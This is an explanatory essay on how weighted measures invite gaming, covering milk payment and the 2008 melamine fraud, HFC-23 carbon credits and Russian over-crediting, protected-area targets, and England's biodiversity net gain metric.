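Many Canadian cheese factories adopted a correction promoted by H. H. Dean of the agricultural college at Guelph, Ontario. They added two to the percentage of fat before dividing the money, so 100 kg of milk with 4% fat earned credit for 6 kg instead of 4. This narrowed the gap in payment between rich and thin milk, but it also let farmers gain by adding water again. If a farmer adds 10 kg of water to that milk, the fat still counts for 4 kg, but the extra 2% now applies to 110 kg and counts for 2.2 kg. His credit rises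 from 6 to 6.2 kg, a gain of 3.3%, compared with 10% under payment by weight.

Other factories measured casein with a separate test and paid for fat and casein together. Adding water then earned farmers nothing, as long as both tests were accurate.

Payment for both fat and protein is now common. In most of the regions where US federal milk orders set minimum prices, buyers pay farmers for the pounds of butterfat, protein and other solids in their milk. Irish co-operatives commonly pay for fat and protein and subtract a per-litre charge that reflects the cost of hauling the milk and removing its water. At a charge of 4 cents a litre, a farmer who added 100 litres of water would lose 4 euros.

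### Estimating protein from nitrogen

The standard way to measure protein in milk comes from the Danish chemist Johan Kjeldahl, who published it in 1883. A laboratory heats the sample in concentrated sulphuric acid, which breaks down the proteins and turns their nitrogen into ammonium. It then adds an alkali to release the nitrogen as ammonia, distils the ammonia into another flask and measures how much there is.

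Milk protein is about 15.7% nitrogen by mass, so the laboratory estimates the protein by multiplying the mass of nitrogen by 1/0.157, or about 6.38. For a litre of milk containing 5 grams of nitrogen, the estimate is 31.9 grams of protein.

The calculation assumes that all the nitrogen comes from protein, which is slightly wrong even for untouched milk. Milk usually contains 180 to 400 parts per million of urea, a waste product of the cow's metabolism, according to *Voltamperometric Discrimination of Urea and Melamine Adulterated Skimmed Milk Powder*. Urea is about 47% nitrogen, so this natural amount adds roughly 0.5 to 1.2 grams per litre to the calculated protein.

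Melamine, a white powder used to make laminates, glues and hard plastic dishes, is about two thirds nitrogen. One gram in a litre of milk adds 0.666 grams of nitrogen, which registers as about 4.2 grams of protein on a test that multiplies nitrogen by 6.38.

Suppose a litre of milk contains 32 grams of protein. If a supplier mixes nine litres of it with one litre of water, each litre of the mixture contains 28.8 grams. Each gram of melamine adds about 4.2 grams to the protein reading, so the supplier has to add 3.2/4.2, or about 0.75 grams, per litre to bring the reading back to 32. For all ten litres, about 7.5 grams of melamine hides a shortfall of 32 grams of protein.

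### Melamine in Chinese infant formula

In September 2008, Chinese newspapers began to report kidney stones in infants who had drunk powdered formula made by the Sanlu Group. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009), a review by World Health Organization staff, reports that investigators found melamine had been added to diluted raw milk at the stations where dairies collected milk from farmers. Traders called the additive "protein essence".

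The stations were numerous and privately run. Chen (2009), of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, points out in *What Can We Learn from the 2008 Melamine Crisis in China?* that no single government agency was clearly responsible for controlling them.

China's standard for raw milk required at least 2.95% protein by weight. The milk in the earlier example starts at about 3.1% and falls to 2.8% after dilution, so a dairy that applied the standard would reject it. Adding melamine brings the measured protein back to 3.1%, and the station can sell ten litres for every nine it bought.

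This harmed children's health. As of 1 December 2008, the Ministry of Health had counted 294,000 affected children and six deaths. The International Risk Governance Council's *Emerging food safety risks* (2010) puts the number of children admitted to hospital at 51,900. Most affected children had no symptoms, so doctors found many cases only because the government offered free examinations. Within three months, doctors had examined more than 20 million children by ultrasound. Gossner and colleagues think the count may still be too low, partly because standard methods can miss small stones.

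Researchers tested 40 packets of Sanlu powder from children's homes and found melamine in 93% of them, with a median of 1,900 milligrams per kilogram and a maximum of 4,700. These amounts are consistent with an attempt to disguise watered milk. If a dairy dried the mixture in the earlier example, the powder would contain roughly 6,500 milligrams per kilogram. Formula would usually contain less, because dairies pool milk from many suppliers and add other ingredients.

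Infants who drank the most affected brand took in an estimated 8.6 to 23.4 milligrams of melamine per kilogram of body weight a day. That December, WHO's experts set the tolerable daily intake at 0.2 milligrams per kilogram. The excess was dangerous because the kidneys excrete melamine quickly and almost unchanged, and at high concentrations it forms crystals in the urinary tract.

Sanlu received complaints from parents as early as December 2007. It found melamine in its products in June 2008 but didn't tell the local government until August. The provincial government learned of the contamination on 9 September, more than four months after the first death. Officials then found contaminated formula from 22 manufacturers, so the fraud is hard to blame on one dishonest supplier.

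In January 2009 a court in Shijiazhuang, where Sanlu was based, sentenced to death a man who had made and sold a melamine powder and another who had added melamine to milk. The authorities executed both that November. Sanlu's former chairwoman received a life sentence, and the company went bankrupt.

### Why payment by protein would not have prevented it

When a dairy pays by volume and sets a minimum protein level, a seller profits from adding water and uses melamine to get the diluted milk accepted. If the dairy pays per gram of protein instead, added water earns nothing, but the seller can make money by adding melamine alone. Adding 0.75 grams to a litre of whole milk raises the measured protein from 32 to 35.2 grams, so the dairy pays for 3.2 grams of protein that the milk doesn't contain.

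Paying for protein by weight is as sound as paying for fat by weight, but a dairy that relies on the Kjeldahl method measures nitrogen and pays for 6.38 times its weight. A gram of melamine is counted as 4.2 grams of protein, so a dishonest seller would profit from adding it even if it cost four times as much per gram as milk protein. Gossner and colleagues describe melamine as cheap and easy to obtain.

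The Babcock test has a similar weakness. The acid leaves fat of any kind undissolved, so the test would count lard or vegetable oil as butterfat if a farmer managed to mix it into the milk. Chemists in 1918 could tell butterfat from substitutes by its density and by the acids it gives off when distilled, but this required laboratory work and took far longer than a creamery's routine test.

The nitrogen test worked well enough while sellers had no cheap source of nitrogen to add, or hadn't thought of adding one. A public warning came in 2007, when pets in the United States suffered kidney failure after someone deliberately added melamine to a pet food ingredient.

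### Testing for melamine and for other nitrogen

China's government responded by testing every batch of raw milk for melamine and stationing inspectors at every major dairy manufacturer. In October 2008 it set interim limits of 1 milligram per kilogram in infant formula and 2.5 in liquid milk and adult milk powder. Melamine at the higher limit raises a protein test result by only about 11 milligrams per kilogram, enough to disguise roughly one litre of water in 3,000, so a seller who stays within the limit has almost nothing to gain.

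Chen reports that all dairy products had met the limits since 14 September 2008 and presents the response as a success. Batch testing probably ended large additions of melamine in the milk it covered. But Chen worked for a government body and relied on official inspection data, and he says little about the months of delay at Sanlu.

A limit of zero would have been harder to apply. Traces of melamine get into food from packaging, pesticides and fertiliser, and Canadian officials found it in 60 of 80 local infant formula products, at no more than 0.35 milligrams per kilogram. Gossner and colleagues add that "zero" in practice means any amount too small for a laboratory's method to detect, and that this amount differs between laboratories.

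A method that works for milk may also fail for other foods. *Toxicological risk of melamine and cyanuric acid in food and feed* reports that extracting melamine with acetonitrile had worked very well on dried milk. With rice and pea protein concentrates, this method couldn't satisfactorily detect even the melamine that the chemists had added. They switched to perchloric acid, which recovered around 70%.

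Faster methods shine infrared light through a sample and use a statistical model to estimate its melamine content from the light it absorbs. The review *Mid-Infrared Spectroscopy as a Valuable Tool to Tackle Food Analysis* describes one such method, which García-Miguel and colleagues developed with 40 samples of infant formula powder. They validated the model on only five samples, too few to show how it would perform on the range of products a dairy handles.

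A test for melamine also doesn't detect other sources of nitrogen. Urea is particularly hard to police because milk naturally contains it, so inspectors can't treat its presence as proof of fraud. A gram of urea adds about 3 grams of apparent protein. If a cow's milk naturally contains 180 parts per million of urea, a seller can raise this to 400, the top of the usual range, and gain about 0.65 grams of apparent protein per litre, enough to hide about 2% of added water. Hiding the 10% in the earlier example would take more than a gram of urea per litre, which a test could easily identify as abnormal.

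Laboratories can avoid this problem by separating the protein before measuring nitrogen. They add trichloroacetic acid, which makes the protein clump together while urea and melamine stay dissolved, and then run the Kjeldahl test on the clumps alone. They don't need to know which chemical a seller might have used. The test still doesn't identify where the protein came from, so a seller could dilute milk and add cheaper protein from soya or peas, and the buyer would pay the milk price for it.

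Extra steps make testing more expensive, and dairies have to repeat them for many small suppliers. If a dairy tests only after pooling the milk, it can reject a contaminated batch but can't tell which station is responsible. Chen thought it unrealistic to rely on government inspection in a country with so many farms and small food manufacturers. He wanted the main effort to go into making producers more honest, which he called a "Long March".

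## Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23: tonnes weighted by warming effect

In the carbon market of the 2000s, some chemical plants could profit by making more of a waste gas, HFC-23, because the market paid them to destroy it. This kind of filler could be profitable even if every measurement was right, whereas adding melamine to milk paid off because the protein test was inaccurate.

HFC-23 is a waste gas that forms when a plant makes HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also an ingredient of non-stick plastics. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, estimate that plants usually produce 1.5 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 per 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. Plants that face no rules or incentives usually release the gas into the air.

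### How the credits worked

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty signed in 1997, limited the emissions of developed countries but let them buy credits for reductions made elsewhere. Under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the sellers were all in developing countries and the buyers in developed ones (Wara, 2008, *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*). A second scheme, Joint Implementation, covered trade between countries with emission limits.

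A credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an amount of another gas with the same warming effect. The conversion used global warming potential, the warming a tonne of a gas causes over a set period, usually a century, compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. The Kyoto rules set this at 11,700 for HFC-23 up to 2012 and 14,800 afterwards. Adam, Western and colleagues (2024) use 14,700 in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*.

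If a project destroys q₁ tonnes of a gas with warming potential g₁, q₂ tonnes of a gas with warming potential g₂ and so on, it earns

q₁g₁ + q₂g₂ + …

credits, less any emissions that the project itself causes. This is a quality-weighted total, with the harm avoided per tonne as the quality score. An unweighted total would treat a tonne of HFC-23 like a tonne of carbon dioxide, and nobody would have built an incinerator for a few hundred tonnes a year. The score wasn't inflated either. By the later figure of 14,800, the original one undervalued each tonne of HFC-23 by about a fifth.

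### Why the money went to one gas

Plants could destroy HFC-23 for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. The price of a CDM credit peaked above €24 in 2008, more than 24 times that cost. Many credits sold for much less. The World Bank bought almost 129 million HFC-23 credits for €775 million, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2010), a campaign group. It paid about €6 per credit, still more than six times the cost.

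Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 cost less than €11,700 and earned about €70,000 at the World Bank's price. A plant that made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year at a waste rate of 3% could earn 3.5 million credits, worth about €21 million. The equipment cost a couple of million dollars per plant, according to Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007), so the credits would pay for it in about a month, leaving aside running costs.

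A buyer who wants the most credits for a given budget looks for the lowest cost per credit. The CDM issued over 540 million credits, about a third of all its credits, to 19 HFC-23 projects. If all of them had sold at €6 each, buyers would have paid about €3.2 billion for work that cost less than €540 million.

Wara told Marketplace that the market was funnelling money into one industry and that this was probably not the best way to spend it. This complaint is about the price of the reductions. If a plant would otherwise have released the gas, each credit represented a full tonne of avoided emissions, however large the profit, and the market was meant to find the cheapest reductions. Whether the plant would have made the gas without the credits is a separate question.

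### Gas made in order to be destroyed

A plant can keep HFC-23 out of the air by burning it or by adjusting its process so that less of it forms, which also yields more HCFC-22. Plants earned credits only for burning the gas, so an operator who reduced the waste rate gave up income.

Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and can easily run at a waste rate of 2%. Without credits, it releases 200 tonnes of HFC-23. If it can earn credits, it burns all the HFC-23 it produces, and the buyers use the credits to emit more than their limits would otherwise allow. The table shows the result for two waste rates.

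| | No credits | Credits, 2% waste | Credits, 3% waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 made (tonnes) | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| HFC-23 released (tonnes) | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Warming effect of the released gas (million tonnes of CO₂) | 2.34 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra emissions by buyers (million tonnes of CO₂) | 0 | 2.34 | 3.51 |
| Total (million tonnes of CO₂) | 2.34 | 2.34 | 3.51 |

At 2% waste, the plant's reduction offsets the buyers' extra emissions, so the total is unchanged. At 3%, the plant earns 2.34 million credits for gas it would have released and another 1.17 million for gas it made in order to destroy. The extra 100 tonnes are filler, though no chemical test could distinguish them from the rest, because they are also HFC-23 and the plant burns all of it. They do no damage at the plant, but their credits allow buyers to emit another 1.17 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

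An operator could also make more HCFC-22 than customers wanted. At a waste rate of 3%, each tonne produced enough HFC-23 to earn 351 credits, worth about €2,100 at the World Bank's price. Kollmuss and colleagues note that credit revenue could exceed the cost of making the HCFC-22 as well as the cost of destroying the waste.

### Two caps on the creditable gas

The danger was clear early on. In October 2004, Schneider (2004) warned the CDM's rule-makers that credits had a large effect on the cost of producing HCFC-22. The rules that followed put two caps on what a plant could claim, according to a note by the UNFCCC, the UN climate body that ran the scheme:

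- The plant could claim credits only for HCFC-22 output up to its highest annual level between 2000 and 2004.
- The creditable waste rate was the lower of 3% and the plant's own lowest annual rate in that period.

Plants qualified only if they had operated for at least three of those five years and no law required them to destroy all their HFC-23. In a UNFCCC text (2005), countries recognised that crediting new plants could raise world production. A side effect of the legal condition was that a government that made destruction compulsory would have ended its own plants' income from credits.

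The caps limited the filler but did not remove it. If the plant in the table had a lowest past rate of 2.5%, it could claim credits for up to 250 tonnes a year. It would gain nothing by raising its waste rate to 3%, but it would lose 585,000 credits a year by running at 2%, which it could easily achieve.

Operators seem to have responded to the caps. Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) found, using data from the registered projects, that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. The plants could evidently run with less waste, so some of the credited gas was probably avoidable.

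Another weakness of the output cap was that plants producing more during the reference period could claim more credits for years afterwards. Carbon Pulse reports that some plants increased HCFC production during the reference period and later received too many credits. Growing demand for refrigerants might explain part of the increase.

A later proposal from the UNFCCC would have set the creditable waste rate at 1%, or up to 1.2% if the plant also destroyed an equivalent amount of gas from production lines that earned no credits. In its example, a plant makes 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, and raising the rate from 1% to 1.2% adds 2 tonnes of creditable HFC-23, or 23,400 credits.

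If the cap were 1% instead of 2.5%, making extra waste would earn no credits, because plants typically can't get below 1% without an incinerator and so would already be making more HFC-23 than they could claim for. The plant in the table would receive 1.17 million credits, half as many as its real reduction justified. At €6 each, they would still bring in three times the cost of burning all 200 tonnes.

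### What happened in Russia when the caps went

Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found the clearest evidence under Joint Implementation in a 2015 *Nature Climate Change* study. They looked at four Russian plants on two sites, KCKK Polymer in the Kirov region and HaloPolymer in Perm. Each site made HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), an insulating gas for electrical equipment with a warming potential of 23,900. The plants burned waste HFC-23 and waste SF₆ and earned 54 million credits.

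The researchers compared the projects' design documents with the monitoring reports that the operators had to file, and with Russia's national emissions figures. Some of the monitoring reports were missing from the public record.

In 2008 and 2009, three of the four plants calculated their credits with the CDM's safeguards. In June 2011 the projects dropped these safeguards and applied the change retroactively from January 2010. Credits were then selling for more than €10. In the second quarter of 2011, waste generation jumped to levels that the plants had never reached or forecast, and it stayed high. The fourth plant, which joined the scheme in 2011–12 and never had safeguards, also raised its waste generation well above past levels.

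Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, reports that the waste rate for SF₆ at one plant reached 16.9%, up from 2% in the past. This increase raises the credits for every 100 tonnes of SF₆ produced from about 48,000 to about 404,000.

Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the four plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of the credits for the periods without safeguards. By the same estimate, 21 to 26 million of the 54 million total were not excess.

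No operator admitted to making gas for the credits, so the researchers inferred the motive from the pattern. The increases came just when extra waste began to earn more credits. They came mostly from a higher waste rate, not higher production, which rules out a busy year for refrigerants. They also affected two different gases at two sites. A switch to purer SF₆ could create more waste SF₆, but it wouldn't explain more HFC-23 at the same time. Kollmuss said in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*, "As researchers we can not prove the fraud."

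The plants' own figures also contain errors. In some periods the operators reported burning more HFC-23 than they had made, and from 2012 one project stopped reporting how much it made. Some of the extra gas may therefore never have been produced. In that case the operators would have inflated a report instead of changing a chemical process, and the credits would have been just as undeserved.

The checks on the projects were weak. In their original documents, the operators of the first two projects said they had already been burning some HFC-23 before the scheme began, which should have reduced their credits. In 2011 they said they had not burned any. One auditing firm, Det Norske Veritas, confirmed the first account, and another, Bureau Veritas, confirmed the second.

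Under Joint Implementation the host country usually approved projects and issued credits itself, and Yeo writes that 97% of credits involved no international oversight. Russia had to give up one of its own emission allowances for every credit it issued, but this gave it little reason to be careful because its industry had shrunk so much after the fall of the Soviet Union that it had plenty of allowances to spare.

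### The European Union stops accepting the credits

Companies in the European Union's emissions trading system could use these credits to cover part of their emissions. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) banned this use of credits for HFC-23 and for nitrous oxide from making adipic acid, a raw material for nylon. According to ThinkToSustain, the ban began on 1 January 2013, but credits from existing projects could be used for four more months.

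One reason was that the high returns encouraged plants to keep making HCFC-22, as IEMA's *EU Regulation 550/2011 published 8 June* (2011) explains. HCFC-22 is a greenhouse gas that also damages the ozone layer. Its use as a refrigerant was already being phased out under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

The Commission adopted the ban on 7 June 2011, the same month the Russian projects removed their safeguards. Kollmuss and colleagues call the timing remarkable because the problem with HFC-23 credits was already well known. The ban stopped European demand for credits from gas that plants produced in order to destroy it, but also ended payment for destroying gas they would have produced anyway.

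### The case for the credits

HFC-23 stays in the air for more than two centuries. Burning it saves an operator no money and produces nothing to sell except credits, so Kollmuss and colleagues think it very likely that the projects caused destruction that would not otherwise have happened, even though they criticise the number of credits. Some earlier burning in the Russian case may be an exception.

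Atmospheric measurements support the claim that the gas was destroyed. Researchers can estimate world emissions from the concentration of HFC-23 at remote stations. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, compared such estimates with the emissions that official reports implied. From 1995 to 2014, which includes the CDM's main years, the two differed by an average of only 700 tonnes a year. If operators had claimed credits for gas they secretly released, measured emissions would have exceeded reported ones. The measurements can't show how much of the burned gas the plants needed to make, because that gas never reached the air.

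Munnings, Leard and Bento studied whether the number of credits was right overall. According to Carbon Pulse, they found substantial over-crediting at some CDM projects and significant under-crediting at others, and concluded that the two may have cancelled out. A cap causes under-crediting when a plant burns more gas than it can claim credits for. If the errors did cancel, there was no net harm to the climate, but the operators who had pushed up their output still did better than the others. The result doesn't apply to the Russian plants, because they no longer had a cap to cause under-crediting.

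### Rules that require destruction

Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required countries that ratify it to destroy HFC-23 from the production of HCFCs and HFCs "to the extent practicable". Projects supported by the treaty's fund may release HFC-23 equal to no more than 0.1% of the mass of the main product, and the United States has applied the same limit to its producers since October 2022. Under that limit, the plant in the table could emit at most 10 tonnes a year. It would receive nothing for making more HFC-23 and would have to pay to burn it.

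India has required its plants to destroy HFC-23 since 2016. China issued similar instructions in 2021 and introduced a standard method for calculating emissions in March 2026. In the European Union, a company can't sell fluorinated greenhouse gases without evidence that the producer destroyed or recovered the HFC-23 formed during production.

Official reports of HFC-23 emissions no longer match atmospheric measurements. China and India began large programmes to cut these emissions in 2015. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated that world emissions should have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017, but the measurements showed an increase.

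Measured emissions of HFC-23 still far exceed reported emissions. In 2024 countries reported making 23,809 tonnes and releasing 1,003, according to *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), by the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Measurements put emissions at about 14,000 tonnes. Other known sources explain only part of the difference, leaving around 10,000 tonnes a year unexplained, equivalent to almost 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

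Nobody knows where all of it comes from. Montzka and colleagues attribute about 40% of the gap in 2023 to eastern China, but large regions, including India and Russia, have no monitoring that could check their reports. The Panel questions whether the reports cover every source. It also describes how an honest operator could report zero emissions by testing the main vent only four times a year, if the gas happens to be going to the incinerator each time.

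## Nature protection counted in hectares, and hectares multiplied by habitat condition

The carbon market multiplied each tonne of gas by its warming effect, but national targets for protecting nature usually count every hectare equally. A government can therefore meet them with land that nobody else wants. England has tried to account for quality by scoring each hectare of habitat on its type and condition.

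### Protecting land that is under little threat

In December 2022 nearly all the world's governments agreed to conserve at least 30% of land and inland waters, and at least 30% of the sea, by 2030. The equivalent targets for 2020 had been 17% and 10%. Countries also set their own goals. In 2003 Madagascar's president announced that he would triple the country's protected areas, from 3% of its territory to almost 10%, by 2008. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, pointed out that area is fairly easy to measure but is a poor guide to conservation prospects without information on where the land is and how well it is managed.

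In *High and Far* (2009), Joppa and Pfaff compared the location of protected areas with that of other land in 147 countries. Protected areas then covered about an eighth of the world's land, but they tended to be in places that people were unlikely to clear even without protection. This supports the old complaint that parks are mostly "rock and ice". A later paper, *Opportunities drive the global distribution of protected areas*, also describes a bias towards unproductive or isolated land, where protection conflicts little with other uses.

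Suppose a government has 100 million to spend on protection. Remote mountain land costs 100 per hectare, and without protection farmers would clear 1% of it over the next few decades. Forest near a growing town costs 2,000 per hectare, and farmers would clear 30% of it in the same period. The government could protect a million hectares of mountain land and prevent the clearing of 10,000, or protect 50,000 hectares of forest and prevent the clearing of 15,000. Protecting the mountain land counts for twenty times as much towards a target set in hectares but saves less habitat.

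Remote land is sometimes the better choice. If the forest cost 4,000 per hectare, the budget would save only 7,500 hectares, and the mountains would be the better purchase. Some mountains also have species found nowhere else, and a road built twenty years from now could expose land that is safe today. Protecting such land early, while it is cheap, may be wise. But a government that looks only at total area has no reason to work any of this out.

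One remedy is to set a target for each kind of land. A country with 80,000 square kilometres of mountains and 20,000 of lowland can meet a 10% target entirely in the mountains. If it has to protect 10% of each, it must protect at least 2,000 square kilometres of lowland. The Convention on Biological Diversity's target for 2010 was to protect 10% of every ecoregion (a large area with its own characteristic plants and animals). Joppa and Pfaff thought that such a rule might make protected areas more effective if each country had to follow it, and that considering threats to the land could also improve results.

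The 2030 target includes wording of this kind. It asks for well-managed areas that represent different ecosystems and gives particular weight to places that are important for biodiversity. But these conditions are harder to check than the percentage, so a government short of its figure for the sea could still reach it by closing a large, distant stretch of water where hardly anybody fishes.

### Forest pledges met with plantations

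The Bonn Challenge, which the German government and the International Union for Conservation of Nature launched in 2011, aims to restore 350 million hectares of forest, roughly the area of India, by 2030. By 2019, 43 countries had pledged nearly 300 million hectares under this and similar schemes. In *Restoring natural forests is the best way to remove atmospheric carbon*, Lewis, Wheeler and Mitchard (2019) examined what these countries planned to grow.

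Twenty-four countries had published detailed plans, covering two thirds of the pledged area. The countries allocated 45% of this land to plantations of commercial trees such as eucalyptus and rubber, 34% to natural forest and 21% to agroforestry, in which farmers grow trees and crops together. Plantations usually meet the United Nations' definition of a forest, which requires an area of more than half a hectare, trees at least five metres tall and canopy over more than 10% of the ground.

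A plantation can take up carbon quickly, at up to 5 tonnes per hectare a year. But owners typically harvest the trees every 10 to 20 years, and most of the carbon returns to the air as the waste, paper and chipboard decompose. A surveyor who visited just before a harvest might find plenty of carbon on land that stores very little on average. Lewis and colleagues estimated how much carbon each kind of planting would add by 2100. The table applies their averages to the full 350 million hectares, divided in the same proportions as in the published plans.

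| Land use | Share of area | Carbon added per hectare (tonnes) | Total carbon added (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural forest | 34% | 120 | 14.3 |
| Agroforestry | 21% | 19 | 1.4 |
| Plantations | 45% | 3 | 0.5 |

The total is about 16 billion tonnes, and almost nine tenths of it comes from natural forest on a third of the land. Although the pledge would look equally complete either way, the 350 million hectares would take up 42 billion tonnes if they all became natural forest and 1.1 billion if they all became plantations.

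The plantations are cheap bulk rather than fraud, since the governments announced them openly and they produce timber and rubber that people want. Lewis and colleagues accept that many landscapes need plantations, but they object to calling them forest restoration and want the definition to exclude those with a single species.

The estimates depend on governments carrying out their plans and on the new natural forests surviving. In a scenario where countries convert those forests to energy crops after 2050, the total falls from 16 billion tonnes to 3 billion. Multiplying area by expected carbon would improve on counting hectares, but the multiplier would still depend on future governments' decisions.

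### The Australian habitat hectare

In the early 2000s, ecologists in the Australian state of Victoria developed a way to weight hectares by habitat condition. An assessor compares a patch of native vegetation with a benchmark for the same type of vegetation in a mature, largely undisturbed state. The assessor scores the patch out of 100, with points for features such as large old trees, a varied understorey, fallen logs and an absence of weeds, and for its size and its links to other vegetation. The patch's area in hectares multiplied by its score, as a fraction of 100, is its number of habitat hectares.

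Ten hectares with a score of 30 count as 3 habitat hectares, and so do 3 hectares with a score of 100. Officials could use habitat hectares to decide how much vegetation a landowner had to protect or improve in return for permission to clear some elsewhere. Under a rule based on area alone, the owner could have cleared excellent woodland and offered the same area of weedy scrub.

Other ecologists disputed whether area and quality could replace each other in this way. A small patch in good condition and a large patch in poor condition can have the same product of area and quality, but they don't support the same species. A bird that needs a territory of 8 hectares can't breed on 3, however good they are, and an orchid that weeds have crowded out gains nothing from another 7 hectares of weeds.

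The score had a similar problem, because the assessor adds up points for different features. Large trees account for 10 points out of 100, so a patch without any can still score 90. Such a patch may be useless to a possum that nests in hollow trunks. Critics also worried that two assessors could score the same patch differently.

Supporters of the method replied that officials would approve some clearing whatever ecologists thought of the arithmetic, and that without a common measure officials would have to compare patches by area or by instinct.

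### How England calculates a biodiversity unit

England requires most new developments to achieve a biodiversity net gain of at least 10%. The rule took effect in February 2024, and developers demonstrate the gain with an official spreadsheet. Defra's *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024), which the government's environment department updated in June 2026, explains the calculation. For land, the number of biodiversity units is

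area in hectares × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Distinctiveness depends on the type of habitat, including how rare it is and how many species it supports. Condition compares a patch with the best state that its type can reach. Strategic significance depends on whether the local plan for nature recovery calls for that habitat in that place. These are the current scores:

| Factor | Scores |
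|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | Very low 0, low 2, medium 4, high 6, very high 8 |
| Condition | Poor 1, fairly poor 1.5, moderate 2, fairly good 2.5, good 3 |
| Strategic significance | Low 1, medium 1.10, high 1.15 |

A hectare can therefore be worth anything from 0 units, for tarmac, to 27.6. Three hectares of medium-distinctiveness grassland in poor condition are worth 12 units (3 × 4 × 1 × 1), the same as one hectare in good condition (1 × 4 × 3 × 1).

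This equality holds for grassland that already exists. A developer who promises new habitat gets fewer units for it, because the spreadsheet deducts units for the difficulty of creating it and the years it will take to mature. If the new habitat is far from the development, it also loses a quarter or half of its units.

Suppose a developer builds on the three poor hectares and has to provide 13.2 units, the 12 lost plus 10%. If deductions for difficulty and delay total 30%, each new hectare in good condition counts for 8.4 units instead of 12, so the developer needs 1.57 hectares, little more than half the area lost.

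The same calculation covers individual trees, which people normally count. The spreadsheet gives each tree an area based on its trunk diameter: 0.0765 hectares for trunks over 90 centimetres and 0.0041 for those of 30 centimetres or less. Newly planted trees normally go into the smallest class, however thin they are, so nineteen saplings can replace a very large tree in the same condition, before the deductions. The developer can't claim extra area for the saplings' expected growth, but also gains none by planting thicker ones, so thin ones are the cheaper choice.

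### Exchanges that the trading rules forbid

A hectare of high-distinctiveness woodland in good condition is worth 18 units. Nine hectares of low-distinctiveness grassland in poor condition are also worth 18. If the total were all that mattered, a developer could fell the wood and sow enough ordinary grass to make up the number. Trading rules prevent this by restricting which units can replace which:

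- Low-distinctiveness land: any habitat in the same band or a higher one can replace it.
- Medium: the replacement must be a medium habitat of the same broad type, such as grassland for grassland, or anything from a higher band.
- High: only the same habitat type will do.
- Very high: the developer has to agree special compensation with the planning authority, with priority for the same habitat type.

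The developer who fells the wood must therefore provide 18 units of the same type of woodland. Defra advises that new woodland of this kind will usually reach only poor or moderate condition, worth 6 or 12 units per hectare. The replacement would cover 1.5 to 3 hectares before the deductions, and more after them.

Developers also have to calculate units for land, hedgerows and watercourses separately, and can't use a surplus in one to cover a shortage in another. Ancient woodland and other irreplaceable habitats are outside the calculation, so no number of units can compensate for their loss. Defra says the rarest habitats are so valuable that developers can't always compensate adequately for losing them. It calls the units a proxy for biodiversity and warns that they don't replace expert advice.

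The rules apply only until the developer has replaced what was lost. The additional 10% can be any habitat in the same category, so a developer who destroys rare grassland can provide that 10% as ordinary scrub.

Defra's biodiversity metric lets developers make up for lost habitat area by improving habitat condition. The metric's original designers recommended in 2010 that developers replace at least one hectare for every hectare lost, so that promises of better condition could not make up for shrinking habitat. The current version has no minimum ratio, and Defra asks developers to maintain the extent of habitat but doesn't require it. One argument against a minimum is that developers who must provide a fixed area may put less effort into its quality.

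### Less habitat and more units

Before the national rule took effect, six English councils already required developers to use an earlier version of the metric to show either no loss or a gain. For *Exploring the ecological outcomes of mandatory biodiversity net gain*, the first study of the rule's likely results, zu Ermgassen, Marsh and colleagues (2021) collected the assessments that developers had submitted to these councils between January 2020 and February 2021.

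The researchers found 90 projects that mentioned an assessment, and 55 of these gave enough information. They removed six that councils had rejected and one house on an estate where the owner was restoring 30 hectares for reasons unrelated to the policy. The remaining projects covered about 1,000 hectares and represented around 6% of England's annual housebuilding and other infrastructure.

The area of non-urban habitat was due to fall by 34%, while the number of biodiversity units was due to rise by 20.5%. If all the units came from non-urban habitat, each remaining hectare would have to score about 83% more than before. Developers planned to reach such scores by replacing common habitats with more distinctive ones and improving the condition of habitats.

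These figures don't prove that wildlife will decline. Much of the lost area was farmland, and a small, flower-rich meadow may well support more species than a large wheat field. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues say the effect is unclear and call for fieldwork to test the metric. However, builders cover the farmland as soon as they start work, when the meadow is still only predicted.

The Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery's *Building for nature* raises the same concern about trading large areas of low-scoring habitat for small areas of high-scoring habitat. It also describes the metric as a poor proxy for wider biodiversity. The assessor scores vegetation and does not have to count birds or insects, so a project could deliver all its promised units without restoring the animals that lived on the site.

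### Scoring a habitat before it exists

A developer's assessment includes habitat that nobody has planted yet, whereas the test that melamine distorted measured milk that already existed. Raising the forecast condition from moderate to good increases the units by half, before deductions, without more land. The developer employs the ecologist who makes the forecast. In the version that zu Ermgassen and colleagues studied, some habitats were expected to take 32 years to mature, and the developer may have closed down by then.

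The starting score also depends on the assessors' judgement. The six councils' developments covered 342 hectares of land that the assessors had classed as modified grassland, which has a distinctiveness score of 2. If they had classed it as neutral grassland, which scores 4, the developers would have owed twice as many units for it.

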